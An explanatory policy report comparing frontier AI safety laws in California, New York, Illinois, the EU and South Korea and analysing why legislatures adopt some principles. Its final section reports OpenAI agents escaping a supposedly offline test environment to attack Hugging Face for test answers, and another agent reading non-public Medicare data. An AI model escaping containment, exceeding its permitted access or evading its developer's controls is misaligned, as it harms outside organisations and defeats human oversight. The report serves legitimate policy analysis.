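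Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but filing involves no safety test. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

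The amended act also has two limits on its scope that SB 53 lacks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that the act exempts academic institutions and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law copies California's definition and thresholds, and New York's penalties and 72-hour deadline. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the main change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The filing requirement and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and commission audits take effect a year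 later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

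The audit tests whether the developer complied with the act, which mostly means whether it wrote an adequate document and followed it. It does not test whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework and excellent records could get a clean report.

State officials may also see less than the auditor does. Illinois gives them access to a redacted audit report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read the full version on request. The developer makes the redactions before officials see the report, though they must be necessary for a reason such as protecting trade secrets or security.

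In September 2026 California passed two laws on the supply of auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors with standards for their independence. According to a legislative summary reproduced by CalMatters, written before AB 1405's final passage, the registry is due by 1 January 2029. Illinois's audit duty begins a year earlier, so Illinois cannot rely on the registry for its first audits.

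### The EU's rules on systemic risk

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects must be able to spread at scale. A model that damaged people's rights across several countries could therefore pose a systemic risk without physically injuring anyone.

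A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. It can then argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because of its capabilities or number of users. Under Article 55, providers of models above the threshold and providers of designated models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents without undue delay, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

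The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into procedures. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept, and to develop, release or use a model only if its risks are within that limit. They must generally let independent evaluators test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so.

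The European code also sets reporting deadlines according to the severity of the incident. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Under California's law, the theft of model weights would not have to be reported until someone was hurt.

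Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

### South Korea and the laws compared

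South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The act's implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, with further conditions on how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

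| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or designation | 10^26, with other conditions |
| Revenue for full duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No minimum | No minimum |
| Level of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Same | Same | Significant impact, no figure | No figure |
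| What developers publish | Framework; report on each release | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted report | Summary of training content; safety documents where needed to reduce risk | Nothing specific to catastrophe |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code | No fixed deadline |
| Outside checks | Voluntary | Voluntary | Yearly audit from 2028 | Evaluators under the code, with exceptions | None required |
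| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 30 million won |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, apart from the filing rule | None, apart from the filing rule | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Order to stop or correct a breach |

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers offer their models in all three states. This is true of the procedural requirements, since a company that wants one procedure for the whole country will use the 72-hour deadline and, from 2028, hire an auditor. However, no state law sets a national limit on how dangerous a model can be.

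### Which dangers the laws name

| Danger | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, New York and Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes, on critical infrastructure | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Loss of control | Crimes with limited human oversight | Evading the developer's or user's control | Yes |
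| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |

South Korea's act names none of these dangers and leaves companies to identify the risks themselves.

The EU code and the three state laws differ most clearly on manipulation. The EU code covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. A signatory must therefore assess whether its model could run a mass persuasion campaign, even though Article 5's ban on manipulation would not apply to most open argument. The state laws cover deception only when it amounts to a crime on their list. A model acting without supervision that cheated people out of more than $1 billion could qualify as a catastrophic risk, if a court treated the thefts as one incident. A model that changed an election result by lying would not qualify unless the lies also led to a listed kind of harm.

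### Models that never leave the company

Developers can use a model internally for months before they release it, or never release it. SB 53 requires a public report when a company "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to others, so internal use alone does not require one. But a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months.

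California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree. In all three states these summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records law, so outsiders will not be able to check whether developers are candid in them.

EU law is weaker on models used only inside a company than its large fines suggest. Its duties on general-purpose models apply to those placed on the EU market. According to a recital, they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Companies that sign the code assess a model's risks during development, but a company that never intended to sell a model could probably keep it outside these rules.

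None of the three state laws mentions AI that automates AI research. Using a frontier model to design its successor is still a use of a frontier model, so the developer's framework should cover the practice if it could foreseeably lead to one of the listed harms. The developer could reply that faster research is not itself dangerous and that it will assess the successor later. The EU code is more explicit, listing the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as a possible source of loss of control.

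The reporting schedule could also be too slow. If automated research let a company replace its best internal model every month, a quarterly summary might describe models the company had already retired.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by December 2026. Unlike the state laws, it would let the federal government suspend a dangerous model.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, or be fined at least $1 million a day. This bill has not passed either, and both will lapse in January 2027.

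The FRONTIER Act would let a company decide whether to release a model and let the government intervene in an emergency, whereas the Senate bill would require the company to give the government information and access before releasing a model. The Senate bill comes closer to the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues want, though government tests alone are not a safety case from the developer.

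### Is compute the right trigger?

A developer can estimate whether a model will cross a compute threshold before training starts, and outsiders can check roughly from the chips and time used. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because training at that scale is expensive. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour.

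The objection is that compute measures effort and the law is concerned with danger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with 37 billion parameters active at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computing power set as the EU threshold and about one-thirtieth of the American one. Yet R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests in January 2025. Companies can also improve a model's answers by using more computation each time it responds, which doesn't add to the training total.

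AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should be a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer examination. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, objected to such policies in general on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. They can both be right, because a crude filter is acceptable if someone can add the dangerous models it misses to the list for examination.

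The European Commission can bring more models under the EU's rules without new legislation by designating them. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass a new law to change them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold by regulation, so on this point SB 53 addresses Newsom's objection less well than the bill he vetoed. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become catastrophically dangerous and need further legislation.

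SB 53 applies only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised model, such as one that only designs viruses, would be exempt at any size, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring it under the law.

Laws could also regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that a law could apply to developers based on their annual spending on AI research. This would cover a rich laboratory whose latest model was small, and it would be harder to avoid by splitting up a training run. It would still miss a cheap copy of a model made by a small company.

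Researchers could settle much of the argument over compute thresholds by running the same tests for weapons and cyber capabilities on many models with known training compute. They would count how many dangerous models fall below each threshold and how many harmless ones exceed it. They should also measure how long models below a threshold take to match those above it. Three years would give governments time to prepare. If it took only six months, a law based on compute alone would cover each new danger only briefly, and regulators would need the power to designate smaller models.

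### Do self-written safety policies limit risk?

SB 53 requires large developers to have rules and follow them, but sets no minimum for what the rules must achieve. Suppose a company's framework forbids the release of a model that gives untrained people substantial help with biological weapons, and tests show that its new model does. The company can add safeguards, hold the model back, or change the rule. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could weaken the rule, release the model the next day with a report on its assessment under the new version, and explain the change several weeks later.

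Companies have reserved the right to adjust their own safety requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, for example, said the company might do so if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Supporters of these laws can answer that a promise on a company's website used to have very little force, but the attorney general can now seek a penalty when a large developer breaks it. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, staff who work on safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they report a breach, which matters because outsiders will rarely know that a company skipped a test.

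The laws also leave other legal duties in place. After a disaster, victims could use a company's framework, or a competitor's stricter one, to argue that the company failed to take reasonable care. The threat of such a lawsuit gives a company more reason to be careful than a $1 million penalty alone, although the lawsuit itself would come too late to prevent the harm.

Enforcement may lead companies to make weaker promises. Once a state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will prefer "we consider outside testing" to "we will not release a model without outside testing", because a vague framework is hard to violate. New York's requirement that frameworks be detailed helps somewhat, and Illinois's auditors may embarrass a company whose policies are too vague to check, but neither state can require a particular safeguard.

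The state laws limit risk mainly where a developer has already promised something specific. Elsewhere, they mostly make it disclose how it manages risk. The EU code goes further by committing signatories to proceed only if risk is acceptable, though each company writes its own criteria for deciding that. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable, regardless of the company's policy.

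Researchers could use the published frameworks to test the laws' effects. They could compare the versions from late 2025, before SB 53 took effect, with later ones, and count the commitments that an outsider could check. For each model that crossed a company's threshold, they could then record whether the company delayed the release, added safeguards or rewrote the threshold. Several delays that cost companies money would be good evidence that the laws limit risk, unless the companies had behaved the same way before the laws. If companies usually rewrote the threshold, legislators would have reason to bring back the ban on unreasonable risk.

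Official evidence will arrive slowly. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and Illinois's first audits will not begin until 2028. Because the same few companies operate in all three states, researchers cannot compare regulated American developers with similar unregulated ones. The nearest comparison group is frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, which do not have to publish a framework, but there may be too few of them to show a pattern.

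## Why legislatures write some principles into law and not others

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, although no such catastrophe has happened. Lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s, yet legislators have rarely extended that duty to other businesses. Neither a principle's popularity nor the number of people already harmed explains this difference. Researchers have studied other causes, such as older law, party politics and lobbying, but most of their evidence is about AI bills in general rather than particular principles.

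### Legal precedent

If precedent matters, principles that existing law already covers should be written into AI legislation more often. Illinois banned discriminatory hiring software by adding a rule to its civil rights act, which already defined the protected groups, and a state agency already took complaints. To stop AI systems from escaping human control, a legislator has to write the definitions from scratch and find someone to enforce the rules.

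State laws fit this explanation fairly well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) lists health care, chatbots and safeguards for innovation as the most common subjects of enacted laws. In *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) describe most state efforts as concrete problem-solving, such as protecting children and preserving familiar legal rights. Chatbots are new, but legislators can regulate them through consumer and child protection law.

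Precedent can also discourage new laws, because legislators have less reason to act where older law already applies. Hung and colleagues found that experts rate finance and health care as highly vulnerable to AI risks, yet federal AI documents give both less attention than they give public administration and national security. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated parts of the American economy, so AI rules for them should be easy to draft. Because precedent could explain either many new laws or few, counts of laws alone cannot test whether it influences legislators.

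Individual provisions are a better test. Colorado's legislature required other businesses to give "principal reasons", as lenders must, and then dropped the requirement, so fifty years of precedent in credit law were not enough to keep it.

Dangerous capabilities had little precedent in AI law but appear in more federal documents than discrimination does, which seems to contradict the explanation that legislatures favor principles with legal precedent. But frontier AI laws borrowed their methods from other areas of law. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois matches the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches. Congress chose the same deadline in 2022 for reporting serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Using familiar tools probably made the laws easier to write.

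But the ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk" also had precedent. American laws on consumer products and chemicals have used that phrase since the 1970s. Newsom vetoed the ban in California and New York repealed it before it took effect, so a lack of precedent doesn't explain why it failed.

### Copying between bills

Legislators often start from someone else's text. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), compared 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions with three model bills, which are templates that interest groups write for legislators to adapt. The 1,804 bills, 1,564 from the states and 240 from Congress, were introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers split each text into sentences and scored how closely the wording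 matched. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model scored 80% or more.

| Model bill | Who promoted it | Highly similar bills |
|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 12 |
| Workday model bill | Reportedly Workday, a human resources software company | 9 |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group | 4 |

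At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4%, matched a template. The closest match was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the ACLU had endorsed. It followed the Lawyers' Committee text almost section by section but left out the part on data security. Matches with the Workday bill fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, and the researchers think press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the drop.

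The test misses shorter borrowings, such as the GDPR's phrase about "legal or similarly significant effects," which appears in most state bills on consequential decisions. The comparison also covers only three templates, all from American interest groups, so it cannot show how often legislators copied from each other.

After the study ended, New York and Illinois took their definition of catastrophic risk and their thresholds from California's SB 53, which is the best evidence that legislatures copy each other. Copying explains how a frontier AI law spread within a year, but not why California passed the first one.

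Pham and colleagues also used software to group the bills by the words they contain, with some bills belonging to more than one group. The largest groups were synthetic content and generative AI (542 bills) and task forces to study AI (531). About half of the federal bills fell at least partly into the task-force group, compared with about a quarter of the state bills. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) puts the task-force share of all bills at roughly 30%. A legislator can vote for a study without deciding what the law should require, so these bills inflate any count of legislative interest.

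None of the seven groups of bills is about explanations, human control or catastrophic risk. A Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems is in the consumer protection group, along with bills on audits and notices. Sorting bills by vocabulary identifies common subjects well, but it tends to put bills on rare subjects into groups about something else.

### Party politics and the economy

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and 32 roll-call votes. It separates consumer-protection bills from the rest, most of which promoted economic development. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for a consumer-protection bill. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills.

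Even with the 16-point gap, 84% of Republicans voted yes, because leaders rarely call a final vote on a bill they expect to lose. The most important party conflict may happen earlier, when a committee declines to take up a bill. States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were more likely to adopt AI laws, although the statistical evidence was weak. Having a neighbouring state with an AI law made no detectable difference to adoption.

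States were also less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared seeming indifferent to people's jobs. The inflation result is doubtful because they used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year and took only a handful of values over such a short period. Anything else that changed nationally, including the pandemic, could have produced the pattern. In some of their models, however, legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills when the economy was weak. Economic conditions also cannot explain why a state chooses one principle over another.

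*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) traces four state efforts to regulate AI between 2019 and 2022. The clearest example is Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some opponents denied that there was a problem. The Republican sponsor then changed his argument to "we need to see inside the black box." Legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias but kept the one that opened the tools' documents to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously.

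(Parinandi and colleagues describe Idaho's law as a ban on algorithmic bias, the part the legislature took out.)

In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. A Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed in 2021 on a party-line vote.

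In a survey of legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans, while the parties supported mandatory risk assessments about equally. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part, so the percentages are rough.

This is good evidence on why laws on explainability so often take the form of disclosure rules. Requirements for notice and publication can win votes from both parties, while rules against racial bias tend to divide them. But Idaho's statute goes further and entitles a defendant to review the calculations behind his own score, which comes close to a right to reasons. Fairness rules still became law despite the division, because Democrats could pass them alone in the states they controlled. Party helps to explain where fairness becomes law and what form it takes. Jacobson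 and colleagues studied only enacted bills, so they cannot show which ideas failed because of party conflict.

### Which bills pass

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found in *How different states are approaching AI* that 22 of 260 state measures from the 2025 sessions had passed by late June. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues examined 385 bills and found most activity in younger, wealthier, Democratic-leaning states. Bills that protect individuals were concentrated in wealthy Democratic states with high poverty, such as California and New York.

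The same team's *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026) sorted 386 bills into three themes. Bills on responsible governance, mostly about how governments run their own operations, passed most often (44 of 114, or 39%). Bills on transparency and trust passed 15.5% of the time, and bills to protect individuals passed least often. The researchers suspect that governance bills meet little ideological resistance, while protective bills require legislators to agree on what is fair.

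A different reading seems to fit their own numbers better. Only six of the 114 governance bills had failed by October 2025 and 64 were still active, so 88% of those with a final outcome had passed. The equivalent figure for transparency bills, 80% of which were still active, is about 78%. Few bills in either theme lost a vote or formally died. The themes differ mostly in how many bills stalled, which can happen because a committee is busy, a sponsor loses interest or an opponent privately lobbies the chair.

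Agreement that something is harmful evidently does not guarantee that a bill will pass quickly, which is also a problem for the fairness argument. Hardly anyone defends sexual deepfakes or child abuse imagery, and bills against them were the most numerous in Brookings' first count, but none had yet become law.

The Brookings themes are too broad to test the three principles. "Transparency" covers deepfakes, chatbots and labels on synthetic content, and a right to reasons could fall under either transparency or protection of the individual. The Future of Privacy Forum tracked a narrower set of 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Only 20, or just under 10%, passed. Governance bills may succeed simply because they require nothing of businesses.

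Legislatures also differ in their capacity to write technical laws. In *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, Langehennig (2025) compared 43 states by a measure that combines legislators' pay, staff and session length. California, New York and Massachusetts rank near the top and introduced many AI bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho introduced one each. Virginia ranks 33rd for capacity but fifth for AI bills, so a legislature does not need high pay or a large staff to introduce many of them. Capacity may have helped California and New York write laws on frontier AI, but Parinandi and colleagues found no significant link between this measure and the adoption of AI laws.

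### What committees tell legislators

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found AI advisory committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published reports. It gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it discussed AI's benefits in each of nine areas, and did the same for risks. Benefits scored higher overall. In government services, benefits received 30 of a possible 36 points and risks received 21. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture.

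The researchers then compared the risks in these reports with those in the 65 research documents behind the AI Risk Repository, the source of the 24 categories that Hung and colleagues used.

| Risk | Committee reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 50% | 33% |
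| Privacy | 44% | 59% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 16% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

With 18 reports, 5% is one report and 16% is three. The article's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, which does not match any whole number of reports. The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the research documents were in the repository because they classify AI risks, and so would tend to mention more of them. That cannot explain why the committees mentioned transparency and unequal performance more often than researchers did.

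The reports may be one reason legislatures have neglected autonomy. Several committees recommended keeping humans involved in AI decisions, but only one report described loss of agency as a risk. Legislators who read them would learn that humans should stay involved but not much about why, so they might accept any human signature as sufficient.

This explanation fails for catastrophic risk. Neither of the sampled reports from California (2023) and Illinois (2024) mentions AI pursuing its own goals, yet both states went on to pass laws that cover loss of control, so legislators must have had other sources. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in the law he signed that September. Expert advice may have mattered a good deal,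 but it came from a different committee, which Newsom appointed after the issue was already prominent.

Committees also hear from some groups more than others. New Jersey's committee had 35 outside contributors, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. This makes the effect of advice hard to separate from the effect of lobbying, though it doesn't prove that companies shaped the conclusions.

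### Organised interests

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several. Legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

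Some politicians, as well as companies, opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress asked for changes or a veto, while Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it.

SB 53 did not ban dangerous releases, and it met less resistance from developers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it, but asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules by following federal or European arrangements. Trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both backed state frontier laws.

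The bills had changed more than the companies. Both developers had published safety frameworks since 2023, so a law requiring them added little to their work and imposed the same duty on competitors.

Companies can influence legislation in ways their public endorsements don't show. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

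Lobbying may have led to the ban's removal, but this sequence of events does not prove it. Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, including that the bill ignored smaller models, which its corporate opponents were not asking him to regulate. Hochul negotiated her changes while Trump was threatening to sue states over their AI laws. The best evidence would come from comparing each draft with the letters that companies and campaigners sent beforehand, and recording whose requests legislators accepted.

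Duties on individual decisions may face more effective opposition than frontier laws, and two Colorado bills described by Jacobson and colleagues suggest why. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on insurance or asked for major changes. A year later, only two witnesses, one from a security trade group and one from Clearview AI, testified against a bill on police and school use of facial recognition. All six academics who gave evidence supported it, and it passed with some Republican votes. Insurers, banks and employers have lobbied state legislatures for decades, while AI developers were newcomers.

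Industry can also push for regulation. The American Bail Coalition, whose members profit when defendants have to pay for release, helped to draft Idaho's law, which requires unusually strong transparency. Software that recommended releasing people without bail threatened the members' business.

The number of companies a law affects also matters. A duty to give reasons for consequential decisions affects every lender, landlord and large employer in a state, and each of these groups has a trade association. A frontier AI law affects only a handful of developers, some of which want it. Developers may overcome the disadvantage of being few as they learn to lobby in every state capital, which Jacobson and colleagues think was already happening.

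### Whether events moved the bills

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was probably the most important event for AI legislation. Parinandi's team found 181 state bills in the five years to 2022, and legislatures considered more than 1,000 in 2025 alone. The two counts use different definitions, but the difference is too large for that to explain. But because ChatGPT raised interest in AI generally, it explains the volume of bills better than the choice of principles.

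The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain the state frontier AI laws. Governor Pritzker signed the last of those laws, in Illinois, on 6 July. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test between 11 and 13 July.

The attack could have helped later bills in Congress and California, but it did not prompt them. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but they had published the draft it grew out of on 4 June. California passed its two laws on AI auditors in September, but legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025. The attack may have won votes in California or changed particular clauses in the FRONTIER Act. Comparing the act's June and July texts could show whether it changed clauses.

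The attack and the warnings that followed it had not produced a new federal statute by December. Most state legislatures had finished their main sessions before July, so the bills they take up in early 2027 will be a better test of whether events shape legislation. If they do, those bills should include rules aimed at what went wrong, such as how developers isolate AI agents during tests, rather than only repeating SB 53.

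Companion chatbots are a clearer case of events shaping a law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in California three months later, and Garcia campaigned for it. Her case helps explain why the law's most detailed duties concern suicide and children, and why legislators dropped an early rule against addictive rewards. A death gives them a specific failure to prevent, but people rarely sue or testify over an adult's gradual loss of independence.

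### Explanations for each principle

Neither a lack of precedent nor ignorance convincingly explains how legislatures have treated explainability. Credit law provides a precedent, and half of the state committees raised transparency or interpretability. Two other explanations are more plausible. The first is that disclosure requirements easily attract votes from both parties and let legislators claim to have acted on transparency without requiring anyone to give reasons. The second is that a duty to give reasons burdens thousands of well-organised businesses, some of which use models they cannot easily explain. Colorado's reversal supports the second explanation, but it is weak evidence because it involves only one state, which also faced a lawsuit and federal pressure at the time.

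Whether legislatures protect human autonomy depends more on precedent. They protect it where an older field of law already recognizes a victim and has a government agency, as with employees, patients and children. This pattern was reinforced because the committees advising them seldom described loss of human agency as a problem, and the cases that reached the news involved deaths. Lobbying seems to have affected the details of bills more than which subjects they covered. It is a likely reason workers' right to sue was dropped from SB 947, but the drafts do not show who asked for that change.

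Of the three principles, catastrophic risk is the one whose passage into law is hardest to explain, and with only three state statutes any answer is partly a guess. State committees said little about it, and no disaster preceded the laws. A few determined legislators probably mattered more here than for the other two principles. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, which was a weaker bill he introduced after the first was vetoed. Developers accepted the weaker version, which made it easier to sign, and New York and Illinois then copied it. If this account is right, the laws passed because their sponsors gave up the ban on dangerous releases, and states that copy the text will also lack that ban.

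## What the coverage means for oversight of frontier systems

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered another organisation's computers without permission. The incidents tested what governments can learn about frontier systems, whether they can stop them and what they can demand from developers.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was not supposed to have internet access. It had switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products. Agents running on the models got out of the environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

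The other incident happened earlier, on 18 June, but became public later. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI said the agent had not seen any personal health records.

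### Whether California required a report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and Counsel Stack reproduces the definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the Hugging Face attack with each kind and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the statute, not a ruling.

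| Kind of incident | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury | Not met |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The conduct appears to qualify, as an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control. The harm was far too small |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control appears met, injury not |
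| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Unclear |

Legislators narrowed some of these categories so that they cover only actual harm while SB 53 was still a bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The fourth kind has three conditions. First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but Arnold and Llerena point out that they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. Second, this must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. That condition appears met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, not deception.

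Arnold and Llerena think the third condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did little financial damage. This may be too strict, since the condition concerns what an incident shows about future risk, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company described it as evidence that agents are "able to work around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels" and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. A prosecutor could use those words to argue that the third condition was met, but would still have to prove deception.

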